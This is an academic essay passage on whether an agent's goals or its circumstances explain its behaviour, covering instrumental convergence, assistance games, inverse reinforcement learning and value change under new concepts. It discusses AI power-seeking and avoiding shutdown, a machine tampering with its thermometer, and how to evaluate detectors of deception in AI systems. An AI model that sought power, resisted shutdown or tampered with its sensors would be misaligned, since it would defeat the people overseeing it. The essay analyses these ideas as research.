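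None of these biases favours survival or resources as such. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because playing allows more choices later, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. He also points out that one option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

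Gallow's assumption that the agent's desires for different outcomes are independent is questionable. An agent that wants paperclips will value almost every world that contains many of them, and the routes to most of those worlds may begin with the same step, such as developing better technology. When a reader raised a case like this in an online discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper, Gallow replied that more plans include the early step, but those plans also leave more to chance. He said these two biases work in opposite directions and he did not know which was stronger.

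Another problem with counting is that the result depends on how one divides up the ends. Suppose A is a hotel with nine rooms, and the traveller's ranking of all twelve places is random. She now turns left with probability 9/12, which reverses the prediction. If she hardly cares which room she gets, the nine rooms should count as roughly one end, but that depends on what she wants, which the map does not show.

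Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges Turner and colleagues' theorem by replacing the state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. One could then make AI systems safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an agent would value all these states alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

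Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. A man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her would rob her if those two preferences were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. The same may be true of an AI system if its training makes some goals much more likely than others. The theorem still holds, but the objection shows that counting all the shuffles equally gives a reasonable forecast only for someone who knows very little about where the agent's goals came from.

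### Machines that serve someone else's preferences

An engineer may be able to give every machine the same final goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now called an assistance game, between a person who knows her own preferences and a robot that does not. The robot's reward is the same as the person's, but it doesn't copy her desires. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. The paper proves that there is a best joint strategy in which the robot's action depends only on the state of the world and its beliefs about her preferences.

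In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If its average estimate of θ is q, it expects these options to be worth 90q, 90(1 − q) and 50. It should make only paperclips if q is above 5/9, only staples if q is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. This resembles the doctor's threshold rule, except that the robot is uncertain about what the person wants.

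Before the robot acts, the person can make two items while it watches. Suppose the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and assumes she makes whichever pair is worth most to her on its own. If she makes two paperclips, it infers that θ is above 1/2, raises its estimate to 3/4, and makes 90 paperclips. If θ is 0.52, her total is 92 × 0.52, or 47.84. She would do better to make one of each, giving up a little value at first to teach the robot. It would then take θ to be 1/2 and make 50 of each, bringing her total to 51.

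Russell also argues that a machine that remains uncertain about people's goals will have a reason to ask for guidance and to let people switch it off, as Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. Omohundro's chess robot has no such reason because it is certain of its goal.

Robots that share this aim, like copies of one program, will treat the same person differently in the same situation only if their beliefs differ. But the designer has to supply a robot's initial beliefs, and these can shape its behavior the way values would. Suppose a robot's prior gives zero probability to every θ below 5/9. Nothing the person does can bring its estimate below 5/9, so in this game it will never choose to make staples. She would see no difference between this robot and one that simply wanted paperclips.

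The robot's model of the person can have a similar effect. If it believes that she always makes what she likes less, then when she makes two paperclips it will conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the usual assumptions that both players know the prior and that the robot's beliefs follow from her actions only under a particular account of how she chooses. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption that she is rational. The designer must then choose another account of how her actions relate to her preferences, and a wrong choice could lead the robot to serve preferences she doesn't have.

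The designer's values are more obvious when a machine serves several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study robots that serve many people at once and note that the impossibility theorems of voting theory apply to them. Suppose two people want only paperclips, a third wants only staples, and the robot knows this for certain. If it maximises the sum of their rewards, it makes 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 180. If it instead maximises the reward of whoever gets least, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 150. Knowing more about these people's preferences would not settle which rule the robot should follow. Wright and Sparks raise a more basic objection, that what people want is sometimes not good. They think machines should reason about which ends are worth pursuing.

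### Same map or different maps

If a hundred travellers with random rankings arrive at the fork, about 75 will turn right. They all have the same map, so the difference between those who turn right and those who turn left must come from their rankings. But if someone moves the junction to the left path, about 75 of the same travellers will turn left instead. Their rankings can't explain that change, because they stayed the same.

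The case for circumstances is therefore strongest when "main driver" means what explains differences in behaviour, provided that the agents want similar things but differ in what they know or face. This is true of Stigler and Becker's two listeners and of two assistance robots with different evidence. The case is much weaker for agents who share both circumstances and information. Even where the case is strong, an agent still needs goals in order to act, since a traveller who did not care where she ended up would, like Alice with the Cheshire Cat, have no reason to choose one road over another.

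On the practical reading, whether circumstances explain more than goals depends on what one wants to change. Someone who wants more travellers to turn right can open six new paths beyond the junction, which would raise the share from 75 to 90 per cent without changing what anyone wants. But only about a tenth of all travellers would then reach any one destination. Bringing them all to the same place would require closing the other paths or changing what they want.

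## Whether behaviour can show which of the two is at work

A traveller who takes the right-hand path may prefer the places it leads to, or she may wrongly believe that the other path is closed. Someone who sees only which way she turns can't tell which explanation is right. The same behaviour fits many different pairs of beliefs and values, which is known as the identification problem. It affects every view described so far, because each of them attributes some behaviour to values or to knowledge. If nothing could ever separate the two explanations, no fact about the traveller would settle which matters more, and the question would only be about how to describe her.

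### Two doctors who always act alike

One doctor puts the probability that her patient is ill at 0.3 and considers missing an illness nine times as bad as treating a patient needlessly. A second doctor thinks illness is twice as likely but considers missing it half as bad as the first doctor does.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of illness | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cost of a miss | 9 | 4.5 |
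| Cost of a needless treatment | 1 | 1.75 |
| Expected cost of withholding treatment | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Expected cost of treating | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both doctors treat, and by the same margin, so they have the same revealed preferences. Economists use this term for preferences inferred from what people choose rather than what they say.

The two doctors still make the same decisions as they learn more. If they agree about how accurate a test is, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor for both. Suppose a test that is right for 90 per cent of the ill and 90 per cent of the healthy comes back negative. The first doctor's probability of illness falls to about 0.05, below her threshold of 0.1, and the second doctor's falls to about 0.14, below her threshold of 0.28, so both now withhold treatment. They would also pay the same for the test beforehand, since it lowers the expected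 cost from 0.7 to 0.34 for each of them.

Observing decisions about more patients won't help either if the second doctor always puts the odds of illness 3.5 times as high as the first does. Her cost ratio is about 2.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, which cancels the difference, so both doctors make the same decisions. An observer who later learned how many of the patients had been ill could tell which set of probabilities was more accurate, but not which doctor held them.

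### Bets and Savage's theorem

The next step is to offer each doctor a bet, in the form of a ticket that pays $1 if the patient turns out to be ill. If a dollar is worth the same to each doctor whether or not the patient is ill, the first will pay up to 30 cents for the ticket and the second up to 60.

But the second doctor may enjoy money less when her patient is ill. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.5 to her then and 1.75 when the patient is healthy. A certain dollar is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1 to her, and the ticket is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so she will pay 30 cents for it, just like the first doctor.

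This trick works for any number of states of the world. Take an agent with probabilities π(s) and utilities u(x), choose any positive number γ(s) for each state, and let E(γ) be the average of these numbers under π. Then a second agent with

π̂(s) = π(s)γ(s) / E(γ) and û(x, s) = u(x) / γ(s)

makes all the same choices, because whatever γ adds to the probability it takes away from the utility. The second doctor comes from the first by setting γ to 2 for illness and 4/7 for health.

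This is possible despite Savage's theorem of 1954. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, only one probability function represents them, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. But the probability function is unique only if utilities are assumed to be the same in every state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this assumption a tacit convention that the axioms do not imply, so the theorem's probabilities need not be the agent's beliefs. Savage's axioms require only that an agent rank outcomes in the same order in every state. The second doctor does that, since she always prefers more money to less, so the theorem assigns her a probability of 0.3 although her actual probability is 0.6.

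The statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made a similar criticism in 1990, with an example about two currencies. In a simplified version, a euro will be worth two dollars if two countries sign a treaty and one dollar if they don't. A trader will swap a ticket that pays $1 if they sign for one that pays $1 if they don't. Anyone who assumes that dollars have the same utility in both states will conclude that she gives the treaty a probability of 1/2. But she will also swap a ticket that pays €1 if they sign for two tickets that each pay €1 if they don't. Anyone who assumes that euros have the same utility in both states will conclude that her probability is 2/3. Her choices satisfy Savage's axioms on either assumption. The same question arises about the goods she can buy with either currency, because their utility may also depend on whether the treaty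 is signed.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, reports that this convention can lead to wrong predictions. When customers can influence their own risks, an insurer may describe a customer's present choices perfectly and still be wrong about what she will prefer after she gets new information. It may then sell her a policy that she is glad to accept but that gives her no reason to be careful.

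The doctors' choices can also differ when they can influence the outcome. Suppose the patient is at risk but not yet ill, and each doctor first gives a preventive drug that both believe stops 60 per cent of cases. The first doctor's probability of illness falls from 0.3 to 0.12, which is still above her threshold, so she treats. The second doctor's falls from 0.6 to 0.24, which is below hers, so she doesn't. An observer can use this difference to tell the doctors apart only if he knows what they believe about the drug. If the second doctor thinks it stops just 46 per cent of cases, she treats too, and her choices match the first doctor's again.

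Karni builds a theory around actions of this kind. He looks for a bet that pays exactly enough in each outcome to offset how good or bad that outcome is. Someone who holds it doesn't care which outcome occurs, so news about her health doesn't change how strongly she prefers, say, dieting to not dieting. An observer can recognise the bet by this pattern in her choices, measure her other utilities against it, and derive a single set of probabilities. The method needs such a bet to exist, which is plausible for a broken leg but much less so for the customer's own death. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two other systems of axioms for agents whose utilities depend on the state, and only one of them yields unique probabilities.

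Jeffrey's decision theory has a further kind of ambiguity. Suppose a woman thinks rain is as likely as not, and on a scale where no news counts as 0, news of rain is worth −1 to her and news of a dry day is worth 1. Now choose a number c and define

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A)).

With c = 0.5, rain has a probability of 1/4 and a value of −2, and a dry day has a probability of 3/4 and a value of 2/3. The average is still 0, and V′ rises whenever V does, so a second woman with these beliefs and desires ranks every proposition about the weather as the first one does. But the first thinks rain and a dry day equally likely, while the second thinks a dry day three times as likely as rain. Any c that keeps 1 + cV(A) positive also works. If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for the agent, no c other than 0 works, but few people would accept that their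 own values have no limit. The philosopher James Joyce proposed adding the agent's own judgements about which propositions are more likely, which amounts to giving up on deriving beliefs from preferences alone.

### Inferring goals from a sequence of actions

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they want a machine to learn a task by watching people. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring an agent's reward function, or goals, from its behaviour. They assume that the observer and the agent both know how the environment responds to each action, and that the observer also knows the agent's whole policy. The agent's beliefs are therefore given, and the observer has to infer only its goals.

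Even then, the answer is not unique. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem as follows. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy and under action a. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, here a single number below 1. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The condition therefore means that the agent can never gain by departing from its policy for one step. Many different R satisfy it, and R = 0 always does, because no action can then gain the agent anything.

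Amin and Singh regard some of this ambiguity as superficial. Adding the same amount to every reward, or measuring rewards in different units, wouldn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment. Other differences are real, but a single environment doesn't reveal them. For example, a woman who drives to work along the coast every morning may want to arrive early and know that the coast road is quicker, or she may simply like the coast road. A new bypass that made the inland road quicker would show which, because she would switch only if she wanted to arrive early.

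Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much freedom there is for an agent that acts with some randomness but prefers better actions. An observer can pick any function v, which says how good it is to be in each state, and find a reward function that goes with it:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′) + v(s).

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, T gives the probability of each next state s′, and λ measures how random the agent's choices are. If v is zero everywhere, the formula describes someone who likes each action for itself and never looks ahead, like the driver who enjoys the coast road. Other choices of v describe people who take the same road because of what comes later.

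More environments help a lot. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a few. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or one environment with two different discount factors, are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. But the agent has to know how each environment works and act optimally in it, by the relevant standard. If the driver hasn't heard about the bypass, she will stay on the coast road even though she wants to be early, and an observer who relies on these theorems will conclude that she likes the sea.

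### Why simplicity does not settle it

People also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both an agent's goals and how it turns them into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent the second of these as a planner, which takes a reward function as input and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is.

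Such a planner is absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three degenerate explanations turn out to be about as simple as any that fit the behaviour:

- the agent cares about nothing and follows the policy regardless;
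- the agent gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes, and takes whatever action pays most at that moment;
- the agent gets a penalty for each of those actions, and takes whatever action pays least.

Every sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. Suppose a doctor wants her patients to recover and chooses well. A doctor who wanted them to die, but always chose the action that served this goal worst, would do exactly the same. A programmer can turn one explanation into the other just by putting a minus sign before the rewards and another before the planner. Further observation can't show which explanation is right, because the two doctors would act alike in every environment.

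These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations like changing a sign are short. That seems fair, though nobody has a satisfactory definition of a reasonable language. Even small differences in length can matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of program. Ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. But nothing guarantees that the absurd explanation will be the longer one.

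Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a full account of human bias would need details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine, and they cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The problem of the mirror image would remain even if the conjecture were false, because if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its mirror image would still be nearly as simple.

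People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. A machine would also need these assumptions to work out what people want.

### What economists and computer scientists assume

Economists have worked on the same question since the 1980s, mainly to predict how people would respond to untried taxes and prices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work alongside inverse reinforcement learning and find that the two fields now use nearly the same equations and face the same identification problem. Counting shows how large the problem is. In a world with ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten numbers, the probability of taking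 the first action in each state. The rewards consist of 20 numbers, and the agent's beliefs about where each action leads consist of 180.

The most common way to reduce the unknowns is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A researcher can then measure those probabilities and treat the beliefs as known. Another assumption fixes the reward of one action in each state. For example, a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction online assumes that someone who stops reading gets a reward of zero from then on, and measures the appeal of the next chapter relative to that. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed reward is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what people would do in new conditions. They give the example of a self-driving car that learned its goals from city traffic. If its designers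 confused what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive badly on country roads.

Some newer methods learn directly from records of what followed each action, without an explicit model of the environment. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still make an assumption about the agent's beliefs. They implicitly assume rational expectations, because they treat what actually happened next as what the agent expected.

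Models inferred from behaviour have worked better in practice than the theorems might suggest. Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to infer which routes people prefer, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists have also fitted models to the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. An observer can make some predictions without knowing which explanation is true, because every explanation that fits the data leads to the same prediction. But Rawat and Rust say there is still little work on how to tell whether people who choose badly are poor at optimising or have irrational beliefs.

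### Whether there is a fact to find

Some theorists conclude that the division between beliefs and values is less basic than it looks. Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, treats an agent's preferences as prior beliefs about what it will observe, without a separate utility function. The agent acts to make these beliefs come true. On this theory, someone who dislikes being cold expects to be warm, and puts on a coat because being cold would be surprising.

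A utility of u translates into a prior probability proportional to eᵘ. For the first doctor, either correct decision has a utility of 0, a needless treatment −1 and a miss −9, so the prior probability of a miss is about 1 in 19,000. If she chooses the action whose outcome has the highest expected log probability under this prior, she treats in exactly the same cases as she would by maximising expected utility. The full theory is more than a restatement of expected utility, because it also gives agents a reason to seek information.

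That translation shows that one kind of mathematical object can represent both values and knowledge, but not that the two play the same role. If the doctor misses several illnesses in a row, she should raise her estimate of how often she misses them, but she should not come to mind missing them less. A model of her therefore has to let evidence freely revise the "beliefs" that represent her knowledge while largely protecting those that represent her values, which is the old difference in direction of fit.

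Interpretationism, a view held by philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, goes further. It holds that, roughly, an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. On this view, if two interpretations make equally good sense of the behaviour, no hidden fact makes one of them right, so it may be neither true nor false that the first doctor gives illness a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.6.

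Interpretationists can appeal to charity as well as simplicity. Davidson thought that an interpreter must treat people as mostly rational and mostly right about the world. Charity rules out interpreting a doctor as wanting her patients dead and always failing. It also favours interpreting a doctor as putting the probability of illness at 0.3 rather than 0.6 if 30 per cent of such patients are ill. The economists' assumption of rational expectations is a very strict form of charity, and it can lead economists to mistake false beliefs for preferences. An economist who assumes that all gamblers know their odds has to explain their losses by a love of gambling, even if some of them think they are about to win.

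The opposite view is that the two doctors differ in their minds even if they never differ in their choices. *realism and representations in decision theory* takes this view of theories in which utility depends on the state, arguing that several representations may determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. This seems right about the doctors, since the first will be more surprised than the second if the patient turns out to be ill. An interpretationist can accept this too, because an interpreter can observe surprise. The theorems show that choices between options do not determine beliefs and values, but choices are only part of what people and animals do. The rats that started to approach the salt lever when their bodies ran short of sodium are also hard to redescribe as having learned something new about levers.

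### Ways to tell beliefs and values apart

If an agent's values are known, an observer can work out its beliefs. Professional tennis comes close to this, because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied where servers aimed: to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. In equilibrium, a server should have the same chance of winning the game whichever direction he picks, since otherwise he would use the better one more. For most of the top players they analysed, the chances differed. They calculated that Rafael Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Novak Djokovic and could have won 91.5 per cent with the best choice of directions, if Djokovic had not adapted. The gain is so large partly because small advantages on each point add up over a game. A player who goes from winning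 50 per cent of points to 55 per cent goes from winning 50 per cent of games to about 62 per cent.

Anderson and colleagues then asked which beliefs would explain the serves that players chose. Given those beliefs, the players' choices were nearly the best available. The researchers conclude that players chose poorly mainly because they held mistaken beliefs about which serves would work, not because they could not optimise.

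But "wants to win" could mean that a server tries to win each serve, each point or the whole game. The model in which he tries to win the game nearly always failed, because it fitted the data only if players were far too pessimistic about their serves. The model in which he tries to win the current point usually fitted best. The beliefs an observer infers therefore depend on which of these goals he assumes, even in a sport with a scoreboard. The range of possible goals is much wider for a doctor or a voter.

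Another remedy is to ask people what they believe. This assumes that they know, answer honestly, and act on the belief they report. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) gives some reason for caution. College players named targets that were too aggressive for them, but their serves were centred further inside the court, much closer to the best targets. Someone who relied on their stated targets would have thought them more daring, or more confident in their accuracy, than their serves showed.

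Experimenters often pay people for accurate reports, using a rule under which honesty earns the most on average. These payments have the same problem as bets. If a dollar is worth 0.5 to the second doctor when the patient is ill and 1.75 when the patient is healthy, she does best by reporting a 0.3 probability of illness, although she believes it is 0.6. She may answer more honestly if she isn't paid.

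A third approach is to look inside the agent, which is easier with a computer program than with a person. This assumes that beliefs and goals are separate enough inside the system to be found, and that researchers can recognise them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why the second assumption is a problem. Testing a deception detector requires examples known to be deceptive, and labelling those examples requires already knowing what the system believes and is trying to achieve. They think this is difficult at best for current language models, and that in the worst case there may be no determinate answer.

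A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner think that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by putting it in many slightly different situations, but a new prompt may also change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts an earlier statement may be honest both times.

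Each of these methods needs some assumption about rationality. The tennis study assumes that players choose well given their beliefs, a questioner assumes that people's reports guide their actions, and a researcher who looks inside a system has to assume what a belief would do there. These assumptions need to be roughly correct. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any simple model of how people turn preferences into actions will contain some error, so it is important to know how far a small error can distort the inferred preferences. For instance, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas psychologists find that people give extra weight to the present. An observer who ignores this may conclude that a man who keeps putting off the dentist doesn't care about his teeth.

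The methods are more convincing together than alone, because they can fail for different reasons. Suppose the first doctor says that the chance of illness is 0.3, about 30 per cent of such patients turn out to be ill, and she looks surprised when this patient is. Someone could still claim that she believed 0.6 all along, but would have to add that she misreported her belief, that it was far higher than her experience supported, and that her surprise had some other cause.

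## Whether learning changes what an agent wants

An observer who works out what an agent wants today can use the answer tomorrow only if the agent still wants the same things. The argument that goals matter more as knowledge grows also depends on goals staying the same, but learning the facts might change them. Knowledge might lead every agent to the same moral values, or change the concepts that an agent's goals depend on.

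### Whether enough knowledge makes an agent moral

The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that if highly developed reasoning helps a being take an impartial view, superintelligent machines may do the most good they can even if nobody makes a special effort to build them that way. A bolder claim is that any conscious agent acts morally once it knows enough.

The argument for the bolder claim starts with an agent that can feel good or bad and learns from those feelings. True beliefs usually help it get what feels good, so it learns to form beliefs carefully and act on them. It also learns what intense suffering is like and that others can suffer in the same way. It then concludes that suffering is bad whoever experiences it. Because it acts on its beliefs, it tries to prevent suffering in others.

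A thought experiment supports the last step. Suppose you will suffer terribly tomorrow unless you press a button. You would press it, although you feel no pain now. Then suppose that a stranger will suffer instead, and that you will feel no guilt or sympathy whatever you do. Many people would still press the button, and defenders of the argument conclude that the same judgement about suffering moves them in both cases. A Humean will answer that these people have a standing desire that others not suffer. The example rules out the feelings that would follow the choice, but not that desire.

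The argument also depends on what "better" means. It defines a rational agent as one that chooses an action over another whenever it reliably learns that the first is better. If "better" means better for the agent's own goals, Humeans can agree, but a stranger's pain may have no bearing on those goals. If it means better in itself, the definition assumes that beliefs about what is good motivate an agent, which Humeans deny. The story about learning from feelings supports only the first meaning, since acting on true beliefs about where to find food helps an agent achieve its goals, while acting on the belief that a stranger's pain is bad may not.

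Moral realists hold that some things really are good or bad, whatever anyone wants. An agent might doubt this and conclude that nothing matters. Defenders reply that even a small doubt about that conclusion is enough. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that nothing matters and gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that suffering is bad. If preventing some suffering is worth 0 on the first view and 1 on the other, its expected value is

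0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01,

which is still more than zero. The philosopher Michael Huemer has used a similar step to argue for moral realism itself.

This calculation would give the opposite answer if the agent thought suffering was more likely to be good than bad. Defenders point out that nearly every human tradition treats suffering as bad, but humans dislike pain, so their agreement is weak evidence about what other minds would conclude. A more serious problem is that the calculation measures how much an action matters, so it would influence only an agent that wants to do what matters. Bostrom's sand-counting machine, for example, could accept the whole calculation without changing what it does.

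Defenders can reply that an agent that stays unmoved doesn't fully know the moral fact, because full knowledge includes knowing what suffering is like. They ask whether the cruellest person alive would behave the same after a week of living through the worst moments of other people's lives. He might well change, but the week could have given him a new aversion, much as illness gave Adams and Dickinson's rats an aversion to a food, so the change would not show that knowledge alone had moved him. Some torturers also know what pain is like and use that knowledge to choose their methods. A defender can say that their knowledge is still incomplete, but if good behaviour is the only test for complete knowledge, no one could be a counterexample.

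The case that knowledge makes all agents moral is therefore weak. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes the more modest claim that a superintelligence will adopt only a goal that fits how it understands itself and the world. Agents could then end up with different goals, but what they want would still depend on what they understand.

### Goals that depend on old concepts

Before hospitals had ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. Doctors who wanted to keep their patients alive did not need to ask whether they cared about brain function, breathing or heartbeat. A ventilator can keep a heart beating after the brain has died, so doctors now have to decide what keeping a patient alive means. This is an example of an ontology shift, a change in the basic concepts an agent uses to describe the world.

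*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that must keep a space at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer determine which states of the world are better.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. But they care about the room, not the thermometer reading, and the machine might find it easier to tamper with the thermometer than to change the room. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows how to define the goal in terms of a model of the world that the agent learns. This prevents the agent from deceiving itself by tampering with its inputs, but it requires some assumptions about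 the environment.

De Blanc's own method translates the old goal into the new model. Each model has a finite set of states. It gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability of what the agent will observe in each state. The agent has a utility function U₀ for the states of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that matches each new state s to one or more old states o, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the average

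U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U₀(o).

To find φ, he also uses a second map, from the old states to the new ones, and adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. For instance, a computer can translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict what a step to the right will do, and translate the answer back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The computer makes the same comparison in the other direction, and does the same for predictions of what the agent will see. It then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

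De Blanc's example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map his program found is roughly as follows, with a row added for an agent that had wanted to stand at location 3.

| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
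|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the agent wanted old location 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the agent wanted old location 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants the right end. The other agent's favourite place used to be both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different places. The map sends the old favourite to new location 4, one step from the right end, but nothing in the agent's old goal favours that location over new location 3, two steps from the left end.

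The method involves other free choices. De Blanc chose how to measure the mismatch, and he gave errors about movement and errors about observation equal weight. His program found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, and he kept the best from ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Two agents that translate in different ways could come to want different things, even if they started with the same old goal and received the same new information. The translation rule would then partly determine what each agent wants, as a value does, although neither agent may ever have thought of it as a value.

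### New understanding and inner conflict

*Ah Motiva 2*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gives a reason to expect such problems well beyond corridors. To value blueberries, a person has to be able to refer to them, which depends on how she recognises them, finds them and picks them up. A friendship also depends on memories, skills and habits of attention, such as spotting the friend in a crowded street. If she lost everything she knew about the friend, it is hard to see how the friendship could survive. On this view, a person's values are spread through much of what she knows, so new knowledge can change them.

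This suggests a dilemma for an agent that learns something far beyond its present concepts. If it makes the new understanding part of its ordinary thinking, it changes the concepts its values depend on, and its values may change with them. If it keeps the new understanding separate, some other part of the agent has to develop and apply it, and that part may have aims of its own. *Ah Motiva 2* compares an agent that keeps the understanding separate to a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology. People who do understand it may take power from the parliament, even though its members never voted to give any up.

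An agent could partly avoid this dilemma by letting its new understanding suggest plans, but following only those whose results have a clear meaning in its old concepts. For example, the corridor agent that wants to reach the right end can go there however many locations lie in between. But an agent with this rule has to give up any plan whose results it can describe only in new terms, and these may include most of a very inventive agent's best plans.

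*Ah Motiva 2* also leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values apart from the rest of its knowledge. Even people can do this to some extent, such as by writing down that someone is a good friend and trusting the note later. The essay adds that some values can survive large changes in understanding. For example, people who want a parliament to make decisions can apply that value to questions nobody has thought of yet. Their value stays the same, but what it leads them to do depends on what the members learn.

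According to one speculative account of the brain, human values depend on knowledge even more directly, because people learn values such as fairness mostly from language and culture, as part of the same model of the world that contains their factual knowledge. Innate rewards such as food and warmth make some of these concepts attractive and others unpleasant, but they leave much of what people value undetermined, especially when basic needs are met. This would explain how a book or a conversation can change what someone cares about. The account is more plausible for ideals than for cravings, since it doesn't explain why rats that lacked sodium suddenly approached a lever that signalled salt without having learned anything new.

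The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, asks how far the rewards an agent responds to determine its values. She describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans a meal she still asks, "meat or dairy?" If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might choose a different dinner. Aronowitz argues that the way people divide up their options is part of what they value, and that Masha is ambivalent about her old religion.

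Aronowitz cites an experiment as evidence that these divisions do not simply follow from present rewards. People watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

Aronowitz's other example is Hamza, a man who cares about birds and knows that windows with a visible coating are much safer for them. When he shops for windows, he thinks only about whether to buy single or double panes, so he buys windows that are worse for birds than others he could have bought. Aronowitz says that a man who regularly does this is ambivalent about birds. But if a reminder about the coating would make him change his order, it seems simpler to say that he values birds and plans badly. His case still shows that someone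 who knew how he ranks outcomes and everything he believes could fail to predict his choice. Aronowitz's argument covers only agents with limited computing power, so the effect should shrink as agents become able to consider more of their options.

### Whether a capable agent would protect its goals

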